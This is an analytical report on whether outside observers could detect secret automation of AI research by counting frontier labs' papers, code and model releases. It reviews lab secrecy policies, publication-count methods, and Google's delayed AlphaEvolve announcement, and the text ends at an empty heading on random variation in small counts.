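|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models worldwide | Further analysis of how close the model comes to defined red lines |
| L3 | At or above the leading models | No release unless that analysis shows an ample, documented safety margin |

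An internal ethics committee must approve any open release at L2 or L3. A new DeepSeek model that was better at hacking than every other open model would therefore need the committee's approval, even if closed American models were better.

The policy also bears directly on research automation. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes a model improving itself, and a model autonomously creating or improving AI systems. So DeepSeek might withhold the weights of a model that could run an internal research loop, for a published safety reason. Since DeepSeek normally releases its weights, a missing release would be much more noticeable there than at OpenAI. The reason would still be ambiguous, because a model could also fail the tests by being too good at hacking or biology.

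According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek's policy promises a model card, a short description of the model, with every release of a general-purpose model, but technical reports only where appropriate. It's unclear whether the policy will last in this form, because the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, the day after publication.

### Causes and dates

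The next table sorts the main restrictions by cause and date. The last column depends on when research automation became substantial, which has no agreed date. At the time of the CSET workshop in July 2025, models were helping with research that people were still running, so earlier restrictions came too soon for an automated research loop to have caused them. The date alone doesn't rule out that cause for restrictions made in 2026.

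| Date | Restriction | Main stated or reported cause | Before substantial research automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | Safety | Yes |
| February 2023 | Google holds papers until the work is in products | Competition | Yes |
| March 2023 | OpenAI leaves methods out of the GPT-4 report | Competition and safety | Yes |
| March 2023 | Anthropic explains why it rarely publishes capabilities research | Safety | Yes |
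| By April 2025 | DeepMind delays "strategic" papers and adds approvals | Competition | Yes |
| Autumn 2025 | Meta adds a review of FAIR papers and cuts jobs | Competition and reorganisation | Probably |
| April 2026 | Meta keeps Muse Spark closed | Competition and safety | Uncertain |
| By July 2026 | DeepMind breaks up the AlphaFold team | Reorganisation | Uncertain |
| September 2026 | OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for Astra | Security | Uncertain |
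| December 2026 | DeepSeek sets conditions for open weights | Safety and security | Uncertain |

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the cutbacks, partly because much of the evidence comes from staff describing internal decisions. Companies have less reason to cite competition in public, where safety sounds better, so their stated safety reasons deserve some suspicion. But those reasons are not always a pretext. OpenAI released GPT-2 once its worries had eased, and it could have made more money from gpt-oss by keeping the weights private.

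In publicly explaining these changes, the labs hardly mention protecting secrets from thieves and foreign governments. OpenAI's charter mentions security only in general terms. Security became important in 2026 mainly because models had become good at hacking. That affects whether a lab can safely release a model, but gives it little reason to withhold an ordinary research paper.

Legal exposure is the explanation with the least evidence. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its disclosure duties, but as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the exemption does not cover models that the law classes as carrying systemic risk. A lab therefore gains no such legal benefit from opening a frontier model, but this doesn't give it a reason for secrecy, and Meta did not cite it when it hesitated over Muse Spark 1.3.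 Copyright lawsuits may better explain why labs are silent about training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the usual definition of open source requires. The link to lawsuits is only a plausible guess, because labs rarely say that they fear being sued.

It would have been a mistake to treat any of the four restrictions at OpenAI and Google up to April 2025 as a sign of secret research acceleration. After April 2025, the labs' stated reasons are less reassuring. A lab that was secretly accelerating its research could truthfully say it was publishing less because of competition, the same explanation Google gave in 2023.

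Outsiders learned about both of Google's rules, and about Meta's extra review, because employees talked to journalists. The Washington Post reported Dean's announcement within about three months. A journalist with sources inside a lab can learn of a new publication rule, and often the reason for it, while papers approved under the old rule are still coming out.

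## What do the counts show, and how far can they be trusted?

Companies' share of the papers at leading AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI also seem to have dropped sharply in 2024. Neither decline is good evidence of research automation. The conference decline began before AI systems could do much research, and the figures for individual labs contain large errors, including a major database that had no papers from Anthropic.

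### Where the numbers come from

Labs don't publish a tally of the research they release, so outsiders have to assemble one. They can draw on several kinds of source:

| Where to count | What it captures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographic databases, such as OpenAlex (free) and Scopus (commercial) | Papers from many journals, conferences and preprint servers, with authors and institutions | Papers on company websites, some conferences, many affiliations |
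| arXiv | Preprints, usually within days of submission | Most affiliations, and anything a lab never posts there |
| Conference proceedings | A complete list of the papers each meeting accepted | Rejected papers, and work that nobody submitted |
| Company websites | Blog posts, technical reports and papers that appear nowhere else | Older pages that the company has moved or removed |
| Code repositories, such as GitHub | Public code and the history of changes to it | Everything in the lab's private repositories |
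| Model hubs, such as Hugging Face | Downloadable weights | Closed models |

A paper counts towards a lab's total only if someone can tell that its authors work there, which can be difficult. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected the preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025. They took affiliations from OpenAlex where they could, and otherwise from the web version of the paper. They then used a language model to classify each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. In a trial on 100 records, three models each classified between 86% and 91% correctly. Even the researchers' own example of the method lists "Computer Science Engineering", evidently a department, as a separate institution.

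Of the 33,061 preprints collected for 2024, 1,902 were classed as written by industry alone, and 9,720 (29%) had no affiliation that could be resolved. If the industry-only count appeared to fall by a fifth the following year, or about 380 papers, the cause could be missing affiliations in the database. Moving those papers to the unresolved group would increase it by only 4%, which few people would notice.

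Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, extracted affiliations directly from 20,549 PDFs because the databases omitted or misrecorded papers from two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. Authors wrote the same Berkeley department's name in different ways, and the software sometimes picked up a postal address along with an institution's name. Three automatic methods disagreed about whether 1,842 of the institutions were companies, so four people checked those by hand, which took about 35 hours. That is reasonable for a single study, but an observer hoping to catch a change at a lab would need to repeat the work every few months.

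### Whole papers and shares of papers

Even with perfect affiliations, someone has to decide how much of a joint paper belongs to a lab. Whole counting gives the lab one paper whenever any of the authors works there. Fractional counting credits an institution with only its authors' share of each paper:

credit for one paper = the lab's authors ÷ all authors

Suppose a lab takes part in three papers one year and three the next, but has more outside co-authors in the second year:

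| Paper | Lab's authors, year 1 | Credit | Lab's authors, year 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 6 of 12 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 2 of 20 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1.7 | | 1.1 |

The whole count stays at three, while the fractional count falls by 35%. An observer who sees only the fractional count could mistake wider collaboration for secrecy.

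Whole counting can mislead in the other direction. If a lab stopped publishing its own projects but its staff still appeared as minor co-authors on university papers, the whole count might barely change. Fractional counting would show most of the drop in the lab's own work. It helps to calculate both and to look at the papers when the two totals diverge.

### Companies at conferences

The best evidence that companies have pulled back from academic publishing comes from conferences, because their proceedings list every accepted paper. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check all 56,800 main-track papers at five leading conferences from 2014 to 2024 for at least one company author and for documentation of things like code, data and hardware. The share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and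 2021 and then fell notably. The researchers checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model had classified about 96% of the affiliations correctly, so misread affiliations probably don't explain the fall.

Coakley and colleagues infer that companies are now publishing fewer papers at these conferences. But a falling share doesn't establish that, because the conferences themselves grew so fast. They accepted 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. The companies' share would have had to fall by about 45% just to keep their number of papers constant. If it had gone from 30% to 20%, for instance, the number would have risen from about 1,985 to 2,405. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

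*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found a similar peak by a different method, counting the papers that acknowledged company funding. Among about 49,800 papers from ten conferences in Scopus, the industry-funded share grew from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Gnewuch and Ruas treat these figures as a lower bound, since authors sometimes forget to mention funding. They also had to substitute another conference for NeurIPS, the largest of the five that Coakley and colleagues studied, because Scopus didn't cover it.

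Yamauchi and Katsurai counted only papers that companies and universities wrote together. The share of such papers at AAAI and IJCAI also rose until 2020 or 2021 and then declined. All three studies include AAAI and IJCAI, so they are not fully independent. But they used different criteria for company involvement (any company author, acknowledged funding and joint authorship), so unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce a peak at about the same time in each.

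The timing counts against automation as the cause. Companies' share of conference papers had already started to fall by 2022, before Google told researchers to hold back papers in February 2023 and well before AI systems could do much research. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving to faster and cheaper outlets, such as arXiv and their own websites. They also mention pressure to cut costs and the pandemic, which encouraged the use of preprints. An observer who used the 2020 share as a baseline would have seen a shortfall by 2022, whether or not research was secretly accelerating.

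These studies also provide little evidence about frontier labs, because they count every company as "industry". In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, the companies that most often wrote papers with universities were Microsoft's Beijing research lab and Alibaba. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten.

### Individual labs

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) give separate figures for the main labs in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. To find out which safety topics companies neglect, they collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used fractional counting and assigned each author to a single institution to avoid counting anyone twice.

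| Institution | Papers, fractional count | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each averaged about 12 papers a year, against about 185 for Google DeepMind. New York University, the least prolific of the six universities, produced more than six times as many papers as OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic publish so few papers that an unusually low year is hard to tell from an ordinary one. Of the three labs, only DeepMind publishes enough for a large fall to be fairly obvious.

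Strauss and colleagues report some evidence of a broad decline in publications between 2023 and 2024. Excluding Meta, for which their data are unreliable, DeepMind had the steepest drop in both absolute and relative terms. They link DeepMind's drop to reports that it was holding back papers for competitive reasons, and to its change from a pure research lab into the developer of the Gemini models.

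However, the counts for Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also fell notably in the same year. Universities had no reason to start hiding their language model research in 2024, and the field was growing quickly. Maganur and Kejriwal's collection of arXiv preprints grew by 51% between those years, and the five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study accepted 36% more papers. Three leading universities are unlikely to have cut back on such a popular subject during that growth. More likely, the database was slow to add recent papers or to match them to institutions. An increase in outside co-authors could also have lowered the fractional counts.

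The same problem would have affected DeepMind, so some of its fall is probably an artefact too. The amount by which DeepMind fell more than the universities is more informative, but that comparison could also be wrong. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023, and researchers began to list "Google DeepMind" as their employer. Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind into one entry, but if the database sometimes failed to recognise the new name, it would have missed papers just when the decline appeared. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it could be checked by reading the affiliations on a sample of the papers.

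In a preprint posted on 16 July 2026, John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford University, and his colleagues counted papers from AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. They identified all 317 that had existed between 1998 and 2025, then searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or last author was from one of the companies. They found 2,077, of which 688 were preprints. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces a report on the study from the magazine *Science*.

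More than half of the companies had no qualifying papers. All the companies together produced about one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI was unusually influential, with nearly 40% of all the citations in the dataset, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

An outsider who wanted to watch named researchers at OpenAI, as one could with American physicists in 1940, would have only eight people to watch. If two or three of them changed jobs, the group would appear to publish much less for an ordinary reason. But the list is short enough to check by hand.

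Ioannidis's rule of counting only first and last authors gives lower totals than other methods would. If the only OpenAI researcher on a paper is the fifth of ten authors, OpenAI gets 1 under whole counting, 0.1 under fractional counting and 0 under Ioannidis's rule. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the preprint, instead describes the rule as counting first or corresponding authors, and in AI the corresponding author is often not the last author. The study also covers only startups, so it leaves out Google DeepMind and Meta, the two labs that were once the most open.

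### Missing papers

OpenAlex, the database behind most of Strauss and colleagues' figures, had no papers from Anthropic. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have been zero every year, so it could not have shown a fall in Anthropic's output. Strauss and colleagues knew this and added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

This fixed one problem, but it meant they measured the labs inconsistently. For Anthropic and OpenAI, they counted every research paper and research blog post on the company's site as generative AI research. For the other institutions, a paper counted only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and acknowledge that they probably underestimated companies' influence as a result.

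Meta's total of 64 is hard to believe for a company that had run a large, open research group for a decade. Yamauchi and Katsurai found 98 papers that Meta wrote with universities at just two conferences, compared with 57 for Google. Their figures are whole counts that cover all AI topics since 2010, so they don't directly contradict Strauss and colleagues, who give Google DeepMind 15 times as many papers as Meta. But they suggest that the ranking depends heavily on which papers are counted.

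The dataset also lacks one of OpenAI's most important papers, a 2022 study by Long Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions. It had about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers in the dataset had 17,709 combined. The dataset includes an earlier version of the work, but without its citations. A plain count would give the paper the same weight as a minor workshop paper, so its absence makes little difference to the count of 64, even though it described much of the method later used in ChatGPT.

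Some of Strauss and colleagues' totals don't agree with each other either. They describe a dataset of 9,439 papers, but their breakdown has 6,104 from universities and 2,157 from companies, which adds up to 8,261. Joint papers can't explain the gap, since counting them in both groups would make the sum too high. The fractional total for the companies is 1,527 in one place and 1,272 in another. None of this matters much for their main argument, which is about the topics that companies study. But an unexplained 17% difference between the company totals is a serious problem for someone trying to detect a fall in output of perhaps 20%.

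### Work that moves elsewhere

A lab can also disclose as much as before, but in places the count doesn't cover. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, calls one version of this the "blogification" of research. Companies announce models and release code or data through blog posts and technical reports because peer review takes months or years. Ghosh pointed out that Ioannidis's team did not track these outputs. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from two companies but left out their system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Gnewuch and Ruas note that Meta put its LLaMA report only on arXiv, so a tally of conference papers would have missed one of the most influential open releases of 2023.

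Papers moving between tracks of a single conference can have the same effect. In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks (the standard tests researchers use to compare models), which Coakley and colleagues excluded from their analysis. If company researchers sent their benchmark papers there instead of to the main track, the companies' measured share would have dropped even if they presented just as much work at the conference. The new track can't explain the whole decline, because it appears at several conferences, but the track opened at about the right time to contribute.

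A major result can now appear far outside the usual channels. In July 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced in a tweet. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions that use only polynomials to turn several complex numbers into the same number of new ones. The Jacobian determinant describes how much such a function stretches or squeezes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, another set of polynomials can always undo the function.

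A counterexample suits such a short format because readers don't have to trust whoever posts it. Given the polynomials, they can check that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse. The result was fully public, yet anyone counting preprints, conference papers or even company blog posts would have recorded nothing that day.

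Most research in AI can't be verified so easily, and a tweet claiming that a new training method works would teach other researchers little without the details. But an observer who wants to avoid false alarms should count results instead of documents. The observer would choose the channels in advance, record where each result first appears, and count it once even if a preprint and a conference paper follow. People might well disagree about what qualifies as a result, but the observer could apply the same definition each year, whereas the mix of blogs, preprints and proceedings changes constantly.

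### Code

Code can reveal more than a paper because people can run it. AI research has become much more open by this measure. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers offering their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The share that offered code and also used openly available data rose from 11% to 64%.

Company papers improved along with the rest. Since 2018 they have generally documented more of the seven items the study tracked than academic papers have. The exception is code, which academic papers shared more often at all five conferences in 2024.

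Company papers became better documented just as companies became more secretive. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge, or work by researchers who still follow academic habits. In that case, secrecy would itself raise the percentage of papers with code. Suppose a lab that publishes 100 papers, 40 of them with code, decides to withhold the 50 most sensitive, only 10 of which would have come with code. Of the 50 papers it still publishes, 30 have code, so its rate of code-sharing rises from 40% to 60% while the number of papers with code falls from 40 to 30. Observers should therefore track the number of releases as well as the rate.

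The study also didn't assess the quality of the code. The language model only checked whether the paper mentioned a link, and a partial release counted the same as a complete one. Coakley and colleagues cite earlier research by Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting, who could execute the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it. For frontier labs, the code's purpose also matters. A lab might release code for running or testing a finished model but keep the training code, and only the training code would show other developers how to build something similar.

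Instead of reading papers, an observer could count the repositories or commits on the labs' GitHub pages. A repository is a project's folder of code and its history, and a commit is one saved set of changes. Both are easy to count automatically but are poor measures of research. A commit might correct a spelling mistake or replace a whole training system. Some teams work in public and save their changes many times a day, while others develop privately and post the finished version as a single commit. Much of the code that AI companies publish is also meant to help customers use their products, so it would keep changing even if the companies disclosed no research.

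AI-written code makes commit counts even less useful. A coding agent can commit after every small step, undo a mistake in another commit, and work on several tasks at once. Suppose three engineers maintain a public library with 30 commits a week, and the number rises to 150 after they start using agents, though the lab reveals no more of its research than before. This inflation would be greatest at a lab that had automated much of its engineering, where the proposed signal is a fall in output. Counting lines of code has the same flaw. Counting new repositories that accompany a research result is better, especially if someone checks whether they include the training code.

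### Weights and training details

Model releases are rarer and more visible than commits, so they are harder to miss. But the number of entries on a model hub exaggerates how much a lab has released. A lab might offer one model in five sizes and two file formats, which makes ten entries, and outside developers then upload their own modified copies. Counting model families by the date of their first release avoids most of this overcounting.

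The count still doesn't measure how good the models are. The gap in ability between a lab's best open model and its best closed one would be more informative. It would have shown that OpenAI became somewhat more open when it released its gpt-oss models, while keeping its most capable models closed. Outsiders can estimate this gap only for models the lab has made available in some form, because they can't test the others.

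A model's published weights don't show how the lab produced them, so transparency scores are more useful here than counts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, gives companies points for disclosing specific facts, such as where their training data came from and how much computing they used. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, with training data and computing among the weakest areas. The 2025 edition used revised questions and covered a somewhat different set of companies, so the true decline may be smaller. The AI Index 2026, Stanford's annual survey of the field, also reports that most notable new models come without their training code and that leading labs have stopped disclosing basic details such as the size of their datasets.

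These scores reflect a kind of secrecy that doesn't show up in publication counts. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, for example, left out the model's architecture and training methods, which would have lowered its score on an index that covers them. But the transparency index has come out only about once a year, which is slow for detecting an acceleration that could be well under way within months.

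## Would research automation make a lab publish less, or more?

Research automation would probably make a lab explain less about how it trains better models, but the lab's total number of papers could easily rise. Automation gives a lab more results to publish and makes papers easier to write, but it also makes some results too valuable to share. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improved the training of Google's own models, shows both effects. Google used one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries for more than a year before announcing it, then published the discovery and the method.

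### When output falls

A lab's output depends on how many publishable projects it finishes (its research volume) as well as on its release share:

research output = research volume × release share

Suppose a lab finishes 100 projects a year and publishes papers on 40% of them. Automation then triples the number of projects to 300, and the lab halves the share it publishes to 20%. It now publishes 60 papers a year instead of 40, a 50% increase, even though it has become much more secretive.

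More generally, if the volume is multiplied by *v* and the release share by *s*, output is multiplied by *v* × *s*. Output therefore falls only if *s* is less than 1/*v*.

| Research volume | Release share that keeps output level | Release share that cuts output by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old volume | 67% of the old share | 53% of the old share |
| 2 times | 50% | 40% |
| 4 times | 25% | 20% |
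| 8 times | 12.5% | 10% |

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives some idea of which row might apply. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. If publishable research had quadrupled, the company would have had to cut the share it released by more than three quarters before its published output fell.

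But publishable research may grow much more slowly than a lab's work as a whole. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Work like this makes a company faster without producing anything it would normally write a paper about.

Limited staff time can also hold back publication. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. Approval of papers could become a bottleneck in the same way. If a lab already publishes 40 papers a year and its reviewers can't handle more, tripling its research would cut the share it releases by two thirds, even if no one decided to be more secretive.

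A lab's total number of papers can also hide opposite changes in different subjects. Suppose a lab finishes 60 projects on making models more capable and publishes 12 of them, and finishes 40 on safety and publishes 30. Automation then triples the number of projects it finishes in each subject, and the lab cuts the share it publishes from 20% to 5% for capabilities and from 75% to 50% for safety. It now publishes 9 capabilities papers and 60 safety papers, so its total rises from 42 to 69 even though the number of capabilities papers falls by a quarter.

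### Reasons to publish less

Labs were withholding useful findings from competitors long before their models could do research. Automating research would make those findings more valuable to a rival that had also automated its own. For example, a more efficient training method would let the rival run more experiments on the same chips, and its AI systems could use the results to improve the method again.

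Rivals can also put a published finding to use faster than before. In the May 2026 newsletter *Import AI 455*, Clark describes rapid progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results from its code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% by December 2025. If a lab releases its code, competitors' agents may now be able to get it running with little human help.

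The best direct evidence that a lab thinks this way comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, access to non-public information, but could redact it from the published assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company might also give that reason for hiding something embarrassing, and the decision was about an outside assessment rather than a research paper. Still, Anthropic would be unlikely to publish in a paper what it would not let METR publish.

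Automation could also reduce the benefit of secrecy. If competitors have automated researchers too, they may find the same result on their own within months. Secrecy would be most useful for findings that took an enormous amount of computing to reach, because rivals could not easily repeat the search.

Automation also changes how much research a lab gives up when a researcher writes a paper. Suppose a paper takes 100 hours to write, and a researcher who directs agents gets four times as much research done per hour as before. Spending those 100 hours on writing now means giving up four times as much research. AI would have to cut the writing time to 25 hours to bring the loss back to its old level. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, and one employee had not personally written any code for about five months. It is unknown whether they also write fewer papers.

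Tighter security could also reduce publication. If a lab divided knowledge of its methods among small teams, fewer people would know enough to write a complete paper. However, the evidence on security mostly concerns models. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected labs to keep their strongest models internal and sell cheaper ones trained on those models' outputs, partly to prevent competitors from using the same technique to copy the strongest models.

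Finally, a paper about an automated research system can reveal how good the model inside it is. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system it describes performed better as the underlying language model improved. If a lab published surprisingly strong results from such a system, competitors could infer that it had a better model than the ones it sold. To hide the model, the lab might hold back the paper until the model's release. Or it might decide that publicity mattered more than secrecy, as Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did with several results in late 2026.

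### Reasons to publish more

AI can draft papers, make figures and tidy code, and automated researchers may produce much of what a paper needs in the course of their research. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which a team of Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. Agents that report results to each other and to their supervisors have already done part of the work of writing a paper.

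The study is also an example of automation adding to a lab's output. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but Anthropic still had a striking safety result that it was willing to share.

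Labs publish safety research partly to earn trust and influence regulation. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark said Anthropic had released its figures on acceleration to give people "a sense of what's coming", and that he wanted lawmakers to understand the subject before they started hearing about it in earnest. Governments could also press labs to publish more. Seven of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought governments might stop labs from keeping research-capable models to themselves, and some of them expected transparency rules.

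Money is another motive for publicizing acceleration. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's essay appeared just as the company was preparing to go public. In Scientific American's coverage, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on the recursive self-improvement "hype train". If Riedl is right, labs have a reason to advertise acceleration even when there is little of it, so a lab whose research really was accelerating would be less likely to go completely quiet.

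### AlphaEvolve and the year before its announcement

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by trial and error. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. The method only works on problems where a computer can score the answer, but much of the engineering behind AI is of this kind.

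One such problem was how to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor is idle, which wastes the unused capacity. An early version of AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing which machine should get each job. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. When the announcement came out on 14 May 2025, the formula had been "in production for over a year", so Google must have been using it by about May 2024.

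AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which sped up one important kernel (a small program that runs a basic operation on the chips) by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. But according to Novikov and colleagues, work that had previously taken engineers several months took days of automated experiments.

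Google had used the scheduling formula, which a research-automation tool discovered, for more than a year before announcing it. The tool later helped to train its own successors. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no such date for the kernel, so it would be wrong to say that Google had been secretly speeding up Gemini's training for over a year.

Someone monitoring DeepMind's publications that year would have had little chance of detecting this. The company had reported on an earlier system of the same kind in 2023, and a gap of a year or two before the next paper is normal. DeepMind's output of papers on generative AI seemed to drop in 2024, but a 0.7% saving in computing can hardly have caused that, so an observer who took the drop as a sign of hidden research automation would have been right that some existed, but only by luck.

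The delay may also have had innocent reasons. Google could measure the formula's benefits only after putting it to use, and the final announcement covered a much more general system with results in mathematics and chip design.

Unlike permanent secrecy, a longer delay before publication lowers a lab's publication count only temporarily. Suppose a lab finishes ten papers a month and publishes each one after six months, then extends the wait to twelve months for all new papers. It still publishes ten a month for the next six months, because those papers were finished under the old rule. It then publishes nothing for six months before returning to ten a month, even though it eventually releases every paper. If the wait had always been twelve months, there would be no gap, but the count would always reflect the lab's output a year earlier. If that output doubled every year, the count would be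 about half the lab's current output.

Google had good commercial reasons to end the delay. Google Cloud later offered AlphaEvolve to customers, and it repeats the figures for scheduling and Gemini's training in its description of the service as proof that the system works. Google DeepMind (2026) published another account a year after the announcement, with examples from outside companies such as Schrödinger, which makes drug-discovery software.

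Publication also helped others build similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, lists three open-source systems developed after its release. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which appeared about five months after the announcement and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google probably didn't lose much, because its scheduling formula suits its own mix of jobs and machines, and competitors don't have the data-centre simulator it used to score the candidates. A general method for training better models would have been far more useful to them, so the publication of AlphaEvolve is weak evidence that Google would publish such a method.

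### Papers, code and weights

These pressures would affect some kinds of research output more than others. The predictions in the table are mostly inferred from how each pressure works, since nobody has measured each one's effect separately.

| Pressure | Papers | Code | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings are worth more to rivals | Fewer on training methods | Less training code | Fewer models that are good at AI research |
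| Staff spend their time directing agents | Fewer on every subject | Fewer documented releases | Little change |
| Security rules tighten | Later and less detailed | Less code that depends on internal systems | Strongest models stay closed |
| Methods reveal an unreleased model | Delayed until the model is out | Delayed with the paper | Little change |
| Writing becomes cheap | More on every subject | More, because agents can clean it up | Little change |
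| Results attract customers, staff and investors | More striking results, perhaps with few details | More demonstrations and customer tools | More small or older models |
| Labs want trust or face regulation | More on safety | More code for testing models | Could go either way |

Code is probably the most sensitive of the three to competition, because agents can run it immediately. A lab might therefore keep publishing papers but stop releasing the training code. But it could still release more code in total if its agents wrote a lot of software for customers.

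Whether a lab releases weights depends more on company strategy, and Meta's policy has moved in both directions. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", though the improvement was slow. The Decoder noted that the same letter signalled more caution about open models. The following summer, he argued in a 14-page letter for distributing superintelligence widely to prevent a concentration of power, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta released an open model that same month. Its systems had probably not stopped helping with research in the meantime, so research automation alone would not easily explain both the earlier caution and the later release.

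### Would a loop end publication or multiply it?

The case that a loop would end publication is strongest for the methods behind the loop itself. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball predicts that AI research will be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors". He thinks most of the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, because AI already improves faster than most people can follow. His forecast isn't specifically about papers. Anthropic's redactions are better evidence, because they show a lab withholding information about its own acceleration to avoid helping competitors.

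The best case for the opposite view is in Clark's newsletter. He relied mainly on public papers and products to estimate a more than 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He also pointed out that labs openly describe automated research as a goal. OpenAI had announced that it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and Anthropic was publishing its work on automated safety researchers, so labs did not seem to be hiding the whole subject.

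This has two problems as evidence that a loop would multiply publication. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he may find the public evidence more convincing because of what he knows privately. Much of his evidence also consists of benchmark scores, which show what a model can do but not how to build it. In one test, Claude models made a small training program run about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A competitor can learn from this that Anthropic's models have become very good at optimising code, but not how Anthropic trained them to do it.

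Automation could therefore reduce some kinds of publication and increase others. A lab has reasons to publicize impressive research by its AI systems and to keep secret how it made them capable of it. Frontier labs already published little about their training methods, so that output could not fall much, while their output of results and safety research could grow a lot. A partly automated lab seems more likely to increase its total output than to reduce it.

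Labs could eventually publish less as automation advances. They need publicity largely because they need customers, recruits and billions of dollars from investors. A lab that could do nearly all of its research with AI would need fewer recruits, and if it were far enough ahead, it might fear that a single careless paper would help a rival catch up. It might then stop publishing almost entirely, but only after much of the acceleration had happened.

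## How large a drop could an observer notice, and how soon?

An observer counting papers could notice a near-total halt in publication at Google DeepMind within a few months. A 30% fall there would probably take between ten months and two years to stand out from ordinary variation. At OpenAI or Anthropic, output could halve and still look like an ordinary slow year. Research also takes time to be published, so an observer might not notice a drop until more than a year after the change that caused it.

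### Random variation in small counts

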